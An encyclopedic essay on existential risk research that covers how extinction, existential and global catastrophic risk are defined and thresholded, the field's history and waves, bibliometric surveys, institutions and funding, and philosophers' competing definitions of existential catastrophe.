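# Existential risk research: how extinction and collapse are defined, estimated and communicated, and who is responsible

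## What existential and global catastrophic risks are

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of how people could prevent them. It covers asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, among other threats. A few philosophers and scientists started the field, which now also draws on risk analysis, ecology, law, archaeology and psychology. The field is named after the most extreme outcomes, but much of the work concerns disasters that humanity would survive. Those disasters have left better records, and one of them could lead to something worse.

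### Three nested terms

Extinction risk is the risk that no humans remain alive (or, on some definitions, neither humans nor their successors). Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been worth. This includes extinction and outcomes in which people survive but can never recover, such as a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Researchers still dispute the exact wording of this definition. Global catastrophic risk is the broadest of the three terms. It is the risk of serious harm on a planetary scale, from which recovery may be possible. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, not an existential one.

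In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Futures*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) also treat existential risk as a particularly severe category of global catastrophic risk, distinguished by whether humanity could recover. This classification goes back to the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which mapped risks by scope and intensity. Scope ranges from a single person through a locality and the globe to all future generations, and intensity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. Losing one hair is personal and imperceptible, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 was global and endurable. Global catastrophic risks are in the upper right of the map, and existential risks are in its far corner, where the harm is terminal and affects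 all future generations.

A global catastrophe can also be a stage on the way to extinction. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide extinction into three phases, in which something starts to cause damage, the damage reaches global scale, and then it reaches everyone. They argue that people have a chance to stop the process at each phase, by preventing the disaster, by responding before it spreads, or by being resilient enough that some survive.

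Writers do not always use these terms as the diagram shows. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, first describe existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic ones. They then adopt a working definition on which a global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one and leaves room for recovery, so no event could be both. Many writers also use "global catastrophic" to mean "global catastrophic but not existential" without saying so. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, instead suggest separating extinction risk from existential risk, because only existential risk depends on assumptions about which futures are desirable.

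### How large a global catastrophe has to be

Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately set no exact cut-off for a global catastrophe. They wrote that a disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, would not count, while one that killed 10 million or cost 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region escaped. They left the range between these examples vague. Readers soon treated the upper example as a threshold. *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage, or more.

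Later writers raised the threshold and expressed it as a share of the population instead of a number of deaths. The Global Challenges Foundation, which publishes regular surveys of these risks, chose a loss of at least 10% of the world's people for its first survey, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). Sundaram and Mani call that figure arbitrary too, though many researchers now use it as shorthand. In *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda on the worst outcomes of climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) raised the threshold to 25% and added the condition that critical systems such as food supply be severely disrupted, within years or decades. They call a 10% loss with the same disruption "global decimation". They concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary, but 25% is meant to mark a loss without precedent and 10% a loss that has one.

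With about eight billion people alive, 10 million deaths would be roughly 0.1% of humanity, while 10% would be 800 million people and 25% would be two billion. The highest threshold is therefore 200 times the lowest. Three pandemics show how much the choice of threshold matters.

| Disaster | Estimated deaths | Share of world population | 10 million deaths? | 10%? | 25% and disruption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
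| Covid-19 | 7 million (official count) to 27 million (excess deaths) | 0.1–0.3% | Yes, on excess deaths | No | No |
| Influenza of 1918 | 17.5–100 million | 0.9–5.3% | Yes | No | No |
| Black Death | About 50 million in Europe; no reliable world count | 5–15% | Yes | Borderline | No |

Whether Covid-19 counts as a global catastrophe under Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition depends on how deaths are counted. The official toll of about 7 million falls inside the range they left vague, but estimates of excess deaths are above the 10 million that would qualify. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier years, so they include people who were never tested. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts them at about 27 million by November 2023. The World Health Organization's estimate is 14.8 million, but it runs only to the end of 2021.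 The pandemic would have had to kill about thirty times as many people as the 27 million estimate to meet the 10% threshold.

Historians' and epidemiologists' estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza differ by a factor of almost six. Our World in Data gives 50 to 100 million. Fabiano (2023) prefers a recent estimate of 17.5 million in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, a background paper on the website of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Fabiano argues that any figure above 25 million needs implausible assumptions, such as that children died at the highest rates. The disagreement doesn't change the result of the test, since even 100 million deaths would have been little more than 5% of the people then alive.

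The Black Death, the plague that swept Europe, the Middle East and North Africa between 1346 and 1353, is hard to classify. Sundaram and Mani report estimates that it killed more than 50% of the global population, which would put it far above every threshold. This appears to be a figure for Europe mistakenly reported as global. Our World in Data gives 50 to 60% for Europe alone and notes that no comprehensive global estimate exists. To kill half of humanity, the plague would have needed a death rate close to Europe's everywhere, including the Americas, which it never reached.

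Fabiano estimates the worldwide death toll region by region. If a third of Europeans died, that was 5.5% of humanity. The same death rate across the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5%, and China, at half the European rate, adds about 3%, for a total of 10%. These numbers imply that Europe held only about a sixth of the world's people, so even if every European had died, those deaths would have been less than 25% of humanity. Using the higher European toll of 50 to 60% and leaving the other regions unchanged raises the total to about 13 or 14%.

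The sum is uncertain because the regional figures behind it are. Records of the plague in Asia are nearly absent, which weakens the figure for China. For Europe, historians extrapolate from well-documented parts of England, France, Italy and Spain, but *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, a study that used pollen to trace abandoned farmland, points to a death rate that differed widely between regions. Luke Muehlhauser's literature review, which Fabiano cites, estimated that the plague killed 5 to 15% of the world's population. The philosopher Toby Ord's range of 5 to 14% adds little support because, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, it draws largely on Muehlhauser's. The best-supported estimate is that the Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity, so it may or may not have passed the 10% mark.

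The only candidate for a 25% population loss is prehistoric. Genetic evidence suggests that tens of thousands of years ago the effective human population outside Africa, meaning the people who passed on their genes, shrank by 40 to 90%. Some researchers link this decline to the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, but others disagree. Fabiano also says the decline took hundreds of generations, which hardly fits a definition based on years or decades.

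The choice of threshold therefore determines how many historical cases there are to learn from. Bostrom and Cirkovic could list the Taiping Rebellion, the two world wars, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and many other cases. At 10% of the world's population, there is one doubtful case in recorded history, and at 25% there is none. A threshold based on world population can also miss near-total loss in one region. Our World in Data estimates that the native population of the Americas fell by about 90% in the century after 1492, through disease, war and enslavement. A death count also misses a permanent dictatorship that came to power without mass killing. This would be an existential catastrophe but not a global catastrophe under the 10% or 25% threshold, so the three terms nest only if global catastrophe is defined more loosely, as serious harm to human well-being.

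### Hazards, and the words for risk

A hazard is whatever causes the damage. Researchers usually study nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, climate change, ecosystem loss, asteroid and comet impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, severe solar storms, artificial intelligence and technologies not yet invented. The United States Congress listed much the same hazards in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, though Sundaram and Mani say its criteria for choosing them are unclear. Some authors add worldwide tyranny. Bostrom and Cirkovic sorted their chapters into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts, but admitted that the sorting was often arbitrary. Famine, for instance, once came mainly from drought but now comes mostly from war, market failure and social breakdown.

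A patch of ice on a pavement is a hazard. Exposure means the people and systems in the hazard's way, in this case everyone who walks down that street. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do more damage, such as brittle bones or worn soles. The ice harms nobody if the street is empty. Bostrom and Cirkovic make the same point about earthquakes, which people cannot stop but which would do little damage if everyone lived in tents or in buildings that could withstand them. Kemp and colleagues add a fourth component, response, because what people do about a hazard can reduce the harm or make it worse.

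Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. If a £400 bicycle has a one in fifty chance of being stolen this year, the expected loss is £8. An owner who cared only about the average outcome would pay up to £8 a year for a lock that removed the risk. This is why unlikely disasters get so much attention in this field. A one in a thousand chance of an event that kills eight billion people has an expected death toll of eight million, which is more than the official count for Covid-19 and doesn't include the value of the generations who would never be born. Philosophers disagree about whether governments or donors should act on such calculations.

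A probability in such a sum can measure a person's uncertainty rather than describe anything in the outside world. Bostrom and Cirkovic use the example of a cave that either has a lion in it or does not. A traveller who cannot tell which has good reason to stay out if the expected harm of going in exceeds the expected benefit. Many risks in the field are similar. Either a large asteroid is on course for the Earth or none is, and the risk partly reflects ignorance until astronomers have traced the orbits of all the dangerous ones.

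### Why the subject is hard

Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected what had gone wrong. Nobody can study human extinction this way, because it has never happened and would leave no one to apply the lesson. Bostrom and Cirkovic conclude that people have to deal with existential risks in advance, because even one failure would be too many. Studying lesser disasters helps somewhat, but as the plague figures show, the worst of them are rare and poorly recorded.

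Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that humanity's survival of past disasters is no longer a reason to expect it to survive the next one, because societies now depend on one another more than ever and have technologies of unprecedented power. The argument applies most strongly to human-made risks. Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for its whole existence, which is some evidence that they seldom kill everyone, but it has lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945.

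The quality of the evidence also differs greatly between hazards. Craters record how often large objects have hit the Earth. If impacts of a certain size have occurred once every thousand years on average, with no trend, then about 0.1% is a sound estimate of the chance of one next year. No comparable record exists for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, so analysts rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic defend this approach, arguing that studying only the risks that can be measured rigorously would mean ignoring many of the largest. But it means that researchers can often show least about the hazards that may matter most, so readers need to know what kind of evidence supports each claim.

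This predicament leads researchers to ask how a concern of a few philosophers and scientists spread to other disciplines, and what the newcomers changed. They ask what makes a catastrophe existential, when a civilisation has collapsed, and whether the collapse could be permanent. They study how hazards and weak systems combine to produce a disaster that neither would cause alone, and how to estimate the probability of an event without precedent. They also ask how bad extinction would be, and how much people now alive should give up to prevent it. Other questions are how researchers should explain such dangers to the public and to governments, and when publishing what they know adds to the danger. Researchers also ask who is responsible for reducing the risk, and who gets to decide.

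## How research on existential risk spread across disciplines

Nobody could study human extinction until people believed it could happen. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020, give four reasons why that took so long. Naturalists largely rejected the idea that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct animals, the mammoth and the mastodon. Until Darwin, scientists tended to set humans apart from the rest of nature. The usual story of how the world would end came from religion, and in it humanity survived in some form. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed might kill everyone was the slow running down of the universe.

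Poets and novelists imagined extinction earlier. In Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) the Earth becomes lifeless, and in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) a plague and other disasters leave a single survivor.

### Scientists who feared their own discoveries

Nuclear weapons brought the question of human extinction into physics and genetics. Physicists soon dismissed an early fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but concern about the genetic effects of radiation lasted longer. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes mutations, joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others in a 1955 manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed nuclear arms since 1957. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had already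 founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. It introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947, first set at seven minutes to midnight.

Biologists and ecologists warned about environmental damage. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described how pesticides accumulate in living tissue and ranked this contamination beside nuclear war as the central problem of the age. In 1972 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used the first computer models of the whole world system to project population, consumption, pollution and resource use together.

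Ideas also moved between disciplines. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing dust into the stratosphere, which blocked the sunlight that plants need. Research on volcanoes pointed to a similar effect. Partly because of this work, the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled the smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war. They concluded in 1983 that the smoke could also darken and cool the planet, an effect Turco named nuclear winter. Their finding changed what people feared from nuclear war, two decades before anyone spoke of existential risk research.

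Beard and Torres call these authors "concerned scientists". Most of them started from one cause and traced its effects to a catastrophe, for example from nuclear war to firestorms, soot in the stratosphere and then famine. Beard and Torres call this the etiological approach, after the medical word for the study of causes. It works well when a disaster has one main cause and a short chain of effects, but it overlooks how vulnerable people are to the hazard. Many concerned scientists opposed civil defence or famine relief, which would have reduced that vulnerability, because they feared that such measures would weaken the case for removing the hazard itself.

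The cosmologist Martin Rees brought the separate warnings together in *Our Final Century* (2003), which covered nuclear war, engineered diseases, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. He gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think the number has little scientific value, but credit the book with drawing scholars and the public to the subject.

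### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres date the field from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on human extinction scenarios. Earlier authors had mostly written about particular threats, but Bostrom treated them as one subject because any of them could stop humanity from reaching its potential. Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Beard and Torres divide the work since 2002 into three waves, which differ in how researchers define the subject, what they value, how they classify risks and what methods they use. In their later summary, Sundaram and Mani put Bostrom in the second wave, apparently because they count the concerned scientists as the first. Beard and Torres place those scientists in the field's prehistory and start the first wave with Bostrom.

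Researchers in the first wave combined two philosophical views. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, so adding people with good lives makes the world better. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Bostrom's classification of disasters reflects the second view. Two of his four classes are futures in which a posthuman civilisation arises but loses, or never achieves, most of what would have been valuable.

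These views also led the first wave to its research problem, which was how to safely develop technologies, including gene editing and artificial intelligence, that might bring about such a future but could also destroy humanity. Researchers kept the etiological method and also began to infer humanity's prospects from the fact that we exist now and not at some other time. According to Beard and Torres, the philosophy limited the field's reach because most people, including most academics, do not want to fill the galaxy with posthumans and may find research with that aim absurd.

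The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. The philosopher Toby Ord co-founded one of its first organisations, Giving What We Can, after deciding to donate a significant part of his income. The movement first concentrated on global poverty. Some members then argued that most of the people who will ever live may live in the future, so protecting the future could help far more people. Nick Beckstead developed this position, which he called longtermism, in a doctoral thesis in philosophy. People can be longtermists without being transhumanists, and whether they most value happiness, art or science.

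Effective altruists compare causes by asking how important each problem is, how neglected it is and how easily people can make progress on it. This test can lead researchers to work on a problem that is not the most likely cause of a catastrophe. If thousands of people already work on climate change and a few dozen work on the control of advanced artificial intelligence, one more researcher may achieve more in the smaller group. Beard and Torres explain effective altruists' interest in artificial intelligence this way, and say the movement saw a similar shortage of work on extreme biological risks. The ranking of causes can change as money and researchers move between them.

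In the third wave, researchers joined from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They objected to the etiological approach because a catastrophe may have many causes that reinforce one another. They also studied vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards. In 2014, for instance, the risk researcher Seth Baum and the Earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh linked global catastrophic risk to planetary boundaries, a framework that sets limits on how far people can safely disturb the Earth's systems. At Cambridge, a philosopher of science, an ecologist, a disaster law specialist, a geneticist, a conservation biologist and Rees wrote a paper on how to classify global catastrophic risks.

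Many third-wave researchers also reject the aim of maximising future value. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who also works in philosophy and public policy, argued that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline. She said it neglected "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity, which build up slowly and have to be studied by several disciplines at once. She also argued that a catastrophe would be bad because it would harm living people, not because of the value a vast future population would have enjoyed. On her view, it makes less sense to separate disasters that end humanity from those that kill a great many people without ending it.

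The waves describe approaches better than they describe periods. Beard and Torres say that later waves did not replace earlier ones and that scholars often took part in several. They place themselves in the third wave, which may influence how they describe its rivals, though they also estimated that effective altruists with longtermist views made up a large share of the field, possibly most of it. The boundaries between waves have also shifted. Beard and Torres link Bayesian reasoning (giving every possibility a probability and revising it as evidence arrives) to the second wave, but Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, the closing chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, lists it among the shared assumptions of the first. Beard adds that other scholars tell the history differently.

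### The 2018 special issue of *Futures*

Many researchers published in journals of futures studies, a discipline that examines which futures are possible, probable and preferable. *World Futures* ran an issue on "survival research" in 2003, and *Futures* ran one on human extinction in 2009. Baum and Tonn (2015), introducing another special issue of *Futures*, listed six names for the subject, including "global megacrisis" and "ultimate harm". They complained that researchers had written a great deal about the philosophy of catastrophe and the size of each threat, but much less about what to do, so their issue contained practical proposals, such as refuges that could operate without any contact with the Earth's surface. The contributors came from a small circle, with Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra writing or co-writing five of the ten papers between them.

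The 2018 issue had a wider range of authors. Many of its fourteen papers (fifteen by the count of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which includes the editorial by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh) began as talks at the centre's first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016. Three papers dealt with global catastrophic risks in general, five with particular risks and remedies, two with the ethics and governance of research, and four with law and policy. Their subjects included criminal trials after disasters, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, the resilience of Korean cities, ways to prevent supervolcanic eruptions and the representation of future generations in British politics. Some of these subjects had no obvious connection with human extinction, but the editors wanted to show that they were related to it.

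The editors observed that most existing research concerned what they called "knock out" events, such as an asteroid impact, a pandemic or the arrival of superintelligent machines, and their direct consequences. Several contributors argued that this focus missed slower routes to disaster. A civilisation might fail through weaknesses that build up over decades, and ecologists understand too little about how ecosystems collapse to be confident of predicting it. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh supported the point with research on mass extinctions, which suggests that ecological communities had already lost resilience before an asteroid or volcanic eruption destroyed them. They cited a study of North American animals and plants at the end of the Cretaceous, when the dinosaurs died out. One continent's fossils cannot establish a general rule, but they weaken the best-known example of a mass extinction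 caused by a single event.

Another group of contributors, who studied the ethics of the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, objected to the attention given to artificial general intelligence. They thought speculation about machines overtaking human intelligence was premature and distracted from the problems that specialised systems were already causing. The editors accepted that a strong focus on some risks can hide others, but replied that work on one kind of risk need not reduce work on another. They thought involving experts and the public in decisions about near-term technology could also make later, more dangerous technology safer.

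In their agenda, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked researchers to work with more disciplines, to study slow and cascading disasters as well as sudden ones, and to move from describing risks to reducing them. Researchers would have to learn, partly from people with long experience of a single threat, how to work with policymakers, technology companies and the public. The editors also wanted researchers to judge new technologies and institutions by their effect on existential risk. John Halstead took this approach to a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, asking whether research on it would raise or lower existential risk overall. This kind of work could cover almost any technology or institution, and the editors admitted that it may be difficult to say where the field ends.

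### Counting the literature

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used two search terms to define the field. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. The search returned 3,437 documents.

They sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works, whether or not they cite each other. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents also cite it, because a shared unusual source is better evidence that two authors work on the same problem. If two papers both cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, and 400 documents in the collection cite it, the link between the two papers grows by 1/400. If both also cite an obscure study of seaweed farming that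 only four documents cite, the link grows by 1/4. Software then adds up the links and looks for groups of documents with strong links to one another and weak links to the rest.

The software works only from reference lists, so the researchers read titles and abstracts to find out what each group was about. They discarded groups that used the search terms in another sense, such as the threat that an illness poses to a patient. About half of the 3,437 documents shared too few references with the others to join the network. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of the search results, in ten clusters. Four clusters concern particular dangers or technologies (pandemics, climate change, new biotechnologies and artificial intelligence), and a fifth concerns food security and the resilience of societies worldwide. Three more, on governance, risk management and reasoning about risk, deal with how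 people respond to danger. The researchers called the remaining two Transhumanism and Foundations.

The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although these totals include some that mention the risks only in passing. Output fell in 2020, except in the Pandemics cluster, probably because researchers turned to Covid-19. The Foundations cluster (which contains the main definitions and philosophical arguments) and the Governance cluster were more dominant before 2010. Work on food supplies after a global disaster formed a separate cluster from about 2015. This pattern fits Beard and Torres's account of a field that began in philosophy and spread to other subjects. It does not test the three waves they describe, because documents with similar references can rest on very different moral views.

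The terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" have spread further than the research programme. Jehn and colleagues found that authors in many fields raise these risks only as a point for discussion. No journal covers the whole field, so a climate scientist and a philosopher who both write about existential risk may never read the same journal. *Futures* is a leading outlet only for the Foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only for the clusters on artificial intelligence and on reasoning and risk.

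About a quarter of each year's publications concern artificial intelligence, and nearly as many concern climate change. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although fear of it prompted much of the early work. Jehn and colleagues explain that nuclear researchers formed their own community decades before Bostrom's terms existed and see little need to use them. The same may be true of ecologists who study ecosystem collapse, which also appears rarely in the results. The counts therefore measure how many people use the field's vocabulary rather than how much is known about each danger.

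A simpler count by Sundaram and Mani shows how much the result depends on the database. Up to 2024, Scopus, a commercial catalogue of academic publications, listed 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Web of Science, a rival catalogue, listed 244 and 76. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed to 64.8% of the Scopus documents, and authors elsewhere in Europe to 38.8%. Southern and Southeast Asia accounted for 3.6%, South America for 3.4% and Africa for 1.1%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because papers with authors in several regions count more than once. Jehn and colleagues similarly found that the United States and Britain accounted for about 60% of publications.

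Both counts miss a lot of relevant work. Sundaram and Mani searched only literature in English, and note that researchers publish many of their ideas in think-tank reports, shared online documents and forums. Technical work on the safety of artificial intelligence often appears on the AI Alignment Forum, and an earlier survey found only a small fraction of such work in academic outlets. Artificial intelligence may therefore make up more than a quarter of the field. Both counts may also miss studies of drought or epidemics in Africa that bear directly on global catastrophe but never use the two terms. The low figure for Africa shows that few African authors use the field's terms in the publications these databases cover, but it is much weaker evidence of how many Africans study the dangers themselves.

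### Institutions and money

The Future of Humanity Institute was for some years the only university centre of its kind. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in the United States in 2011, CSER and the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley, and a group in Freiburg began studying the law and governance of existential risk. Hilary Greaves, who had moved from the philosophy of physics to moral philosophy to have more effect on the world, founded the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford in 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute, where much of the field's basic theory originated, closed in 2024.

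Effective altruists supported much of this expansion. Beard and Torres consider money the movement's most significant contribution to the field, since it helped to create new centres and supported existing ones. They also suspect, but have not shown, that some researchers have kept quiet about the faults of the field or the movement for fear of losing funding. If so, the competition between subjects that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to avoid may exist over grants.

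Donors' priorities match the pattern of publications fairly well. The movement favoured artificial intelligence, the subject of a quarter of the literature, while research on ecosystem collapse is scarce. But Jehn and colleagues trace the interest in artificial intelligence to the field's early scholars, many of whom cared about it from the start. Publication counts cannot show how much of the pattern is due to money and how much to these scholars' own interests, and each probably strengthened the other.

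Some funding comes from outside effective altruism. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the 2016 Cambridge conference, some of the papers in the 2018 issue and Beard and Torres's history. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, supported the study by Jehn and colleagues. Much of the evidence about the field comes from its own members and funders. Jehn works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and Sundaram and Mani work at CSER. Jehn and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can check the counts, but insiders judged which clusters belonged to the field.

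About three-quarters of the authors in the bibliometric study are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Beard and Torres expect a more balanced field to rely less on utilitarian calculation. They cite a reanalysis of 40 studies in which men, on average, preferred utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas more strongly than women did. That average is weak evidence about the few people who choose a career in this field. Geography has a clearer effect on who can join, because most of the main centres and almost all of the regular conferences are in Britain and the United States, which leaves researchers elsewhere with fewer ways to take part. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank that studies these risks from a Latin American perspective, is one of the newer organisations trying to widen the field.

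Sundaram and Mani's 2025 survey lists four university institutes mainly dedicated to global catastrophic or existential risk: CSER, the closed institute at Oxford, a graduate school of "human survivability" at Kyoto University, and a centre for philosophy and the future of humanity at Peking University. Sundaram and Mani nevertheless write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on the subject, perhaps excluding the two Asian institutes because neither uses the standard terms in its name. The survey also lists fourteen university centres that treat existential risk as one subject among several, eleven in the United States and three in Europe. One of the European centres is a humanities programme, the Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies at Heidelberg, which the survey mistakenly places in Hamburg.

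## How existential catastrophe is defined

Philosophers had already defined the central term of existential risk research when ecologists, lawyers and risk analysts joined the field. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) described an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later definitions also include both extinction and lost potential. Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but judging how much potential an event destroys requires some view of which futures are worth having, and people disagree about that.

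Writers also confuse the risk of a catastrophe with the catastrophe itself. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, cites a paper on engineered diseases that assumes each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that only one pandemic in ten thousand would put humanity in any danger of extinction, but the intended meaning was probably that one in ten thousand would cause extinction.

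### Bostrom's classes and Ord's potential

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal. A terminal harm either kills someone or irreversibly ruins the life they hoped to lead, as a life sentence in prison does. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope. Bostrom therefore calls a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years an endurable global risk, however horrible, and says that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential catastrophe. He judges risk by what people know at the time, so he counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because people wrongly feared it would ignite the atmosphere.

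Bostrom sorted the outcomes into four classes and took some of their names from a poem by T. S. Eliot. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman, by which he means greatly enhanced in intellect, body and lifespan. In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and permanently loses the things people value.

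In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition to refer to "premature" extinction and the destruction of life's "potential for desirable future development". He also reorganised the four classes around technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In the first class, humanity dies out before reaching that stage. In the second, it survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or stops progressing. In the third, it reaches maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity but is ruined before making much use of it. A comfortable society that permanently stopped inventing things at roughly today's level would fall into the second class, and so count as an existential catastrophe.

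Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, and without mentioning technology, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord uses "humanity" to mean humans and any worthwhile successors, and he deliberately does not specify how the range of possible futures determines our potential. The destruction can take the form of extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a permanent dystopia. It need not be total, and Ord leaves the threshold vague, but he says that very little of the potential remains afterwards. Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" to the definition to make this clear, and would put smaller permanent losses in a separate category.

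An existential catastrophe in Ord's sense might not look like a disaster to anyone living through it. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer at once but whose later life may be ruined. Ord argues that if our potential greatly exceeds what civilisation has achieved so far, anything that locks in the present state is an existential catastrophe. People might even want such an outcome. They could permanently adopt one fundamentalist religion, or replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, and believe they had done well. A catastrophe can also happen before the harm it causes. If this century's emissions made a climatic disaster in a later century unavoidable, Ord would date the catastrophe to this century.

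### Which extinctions count

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023), the founder of the Global Priorities Institute, tests these definitions against one another. She starts with the simplest, which defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. This is too broad in one respect, because humanity will certainly die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy, and no one could prevent an extinction that came as late as physics allows. The definition therefore has to specify that the extinction is premature.

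Definitions that refer to the human species have a problem too. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that over millions of years humans evolve into a new species that is wiser, healthier and more altruistic. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but most people would be glad of the change. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction. Greaves accepts that being replaced by successors that people build, such as enhanced humans or artificial minds, need not be a catastrophe either, as long as they have the intelligence and the capacity for feeling that make humans matter. An empty Earth would also not be a catastrophe if our descendants had moved to other planets and flourished there. The survival of unrelated aliens, however, would not make up for the loss of all life from Earth.

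Greaves's second candidate is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Torres had already identified a problem with this kind of wording. Suppose engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, and the copy multiplies and improves itself until its descendants are far cleverer than any human. They exterminate humanity, settle the galaxy and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and achieved a great deal, so Bostrom's wording would not count the extermination as an existential catastrophe. Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction, and proposed to solve it by specifying who is harmed. An existential catastrophe would then be a terminal harm, everywhere and across generations, to the present population or to any future population "that we care about".

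This gives the right answer in both cases, but makes the answer depend on what "we" care about. Torres accepted that no fact can settle such questions. Some transhumanists measure progress by growth and computing power, while an anarcho-primitivist may think humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. According to the critical book *Calamity Theory*, Torres later defined an existential risk as any event that permanently stops us from using a large part of the universe's available energy to create astronomical amounts of what we value. That definition is at least as expansive as anything in Bostrom. Torres has since become one of the best-known critics of this way of thinking.

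Greaves moves on from extinction for a different reason. A definition limited to extinction leaves out disasters that people survive. Nuclear war or a pandemic could reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. An oppressive world government could use new technology to stay in power for ever. Extreme climate change could permanently lower the number of people the Earth can feed without bringing the date of extinction any closer. Researchers worry about these outcomes for much the same reasons as extinction, so Greaves looks for a definition that covers anything about as bad as premature extinction or worse. She assumes for this purpose that extinction would be enormously bad, which some philosophers deny.

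### Loss of actual value

One definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as what the world would lose if everyone died immediately and painlessly.

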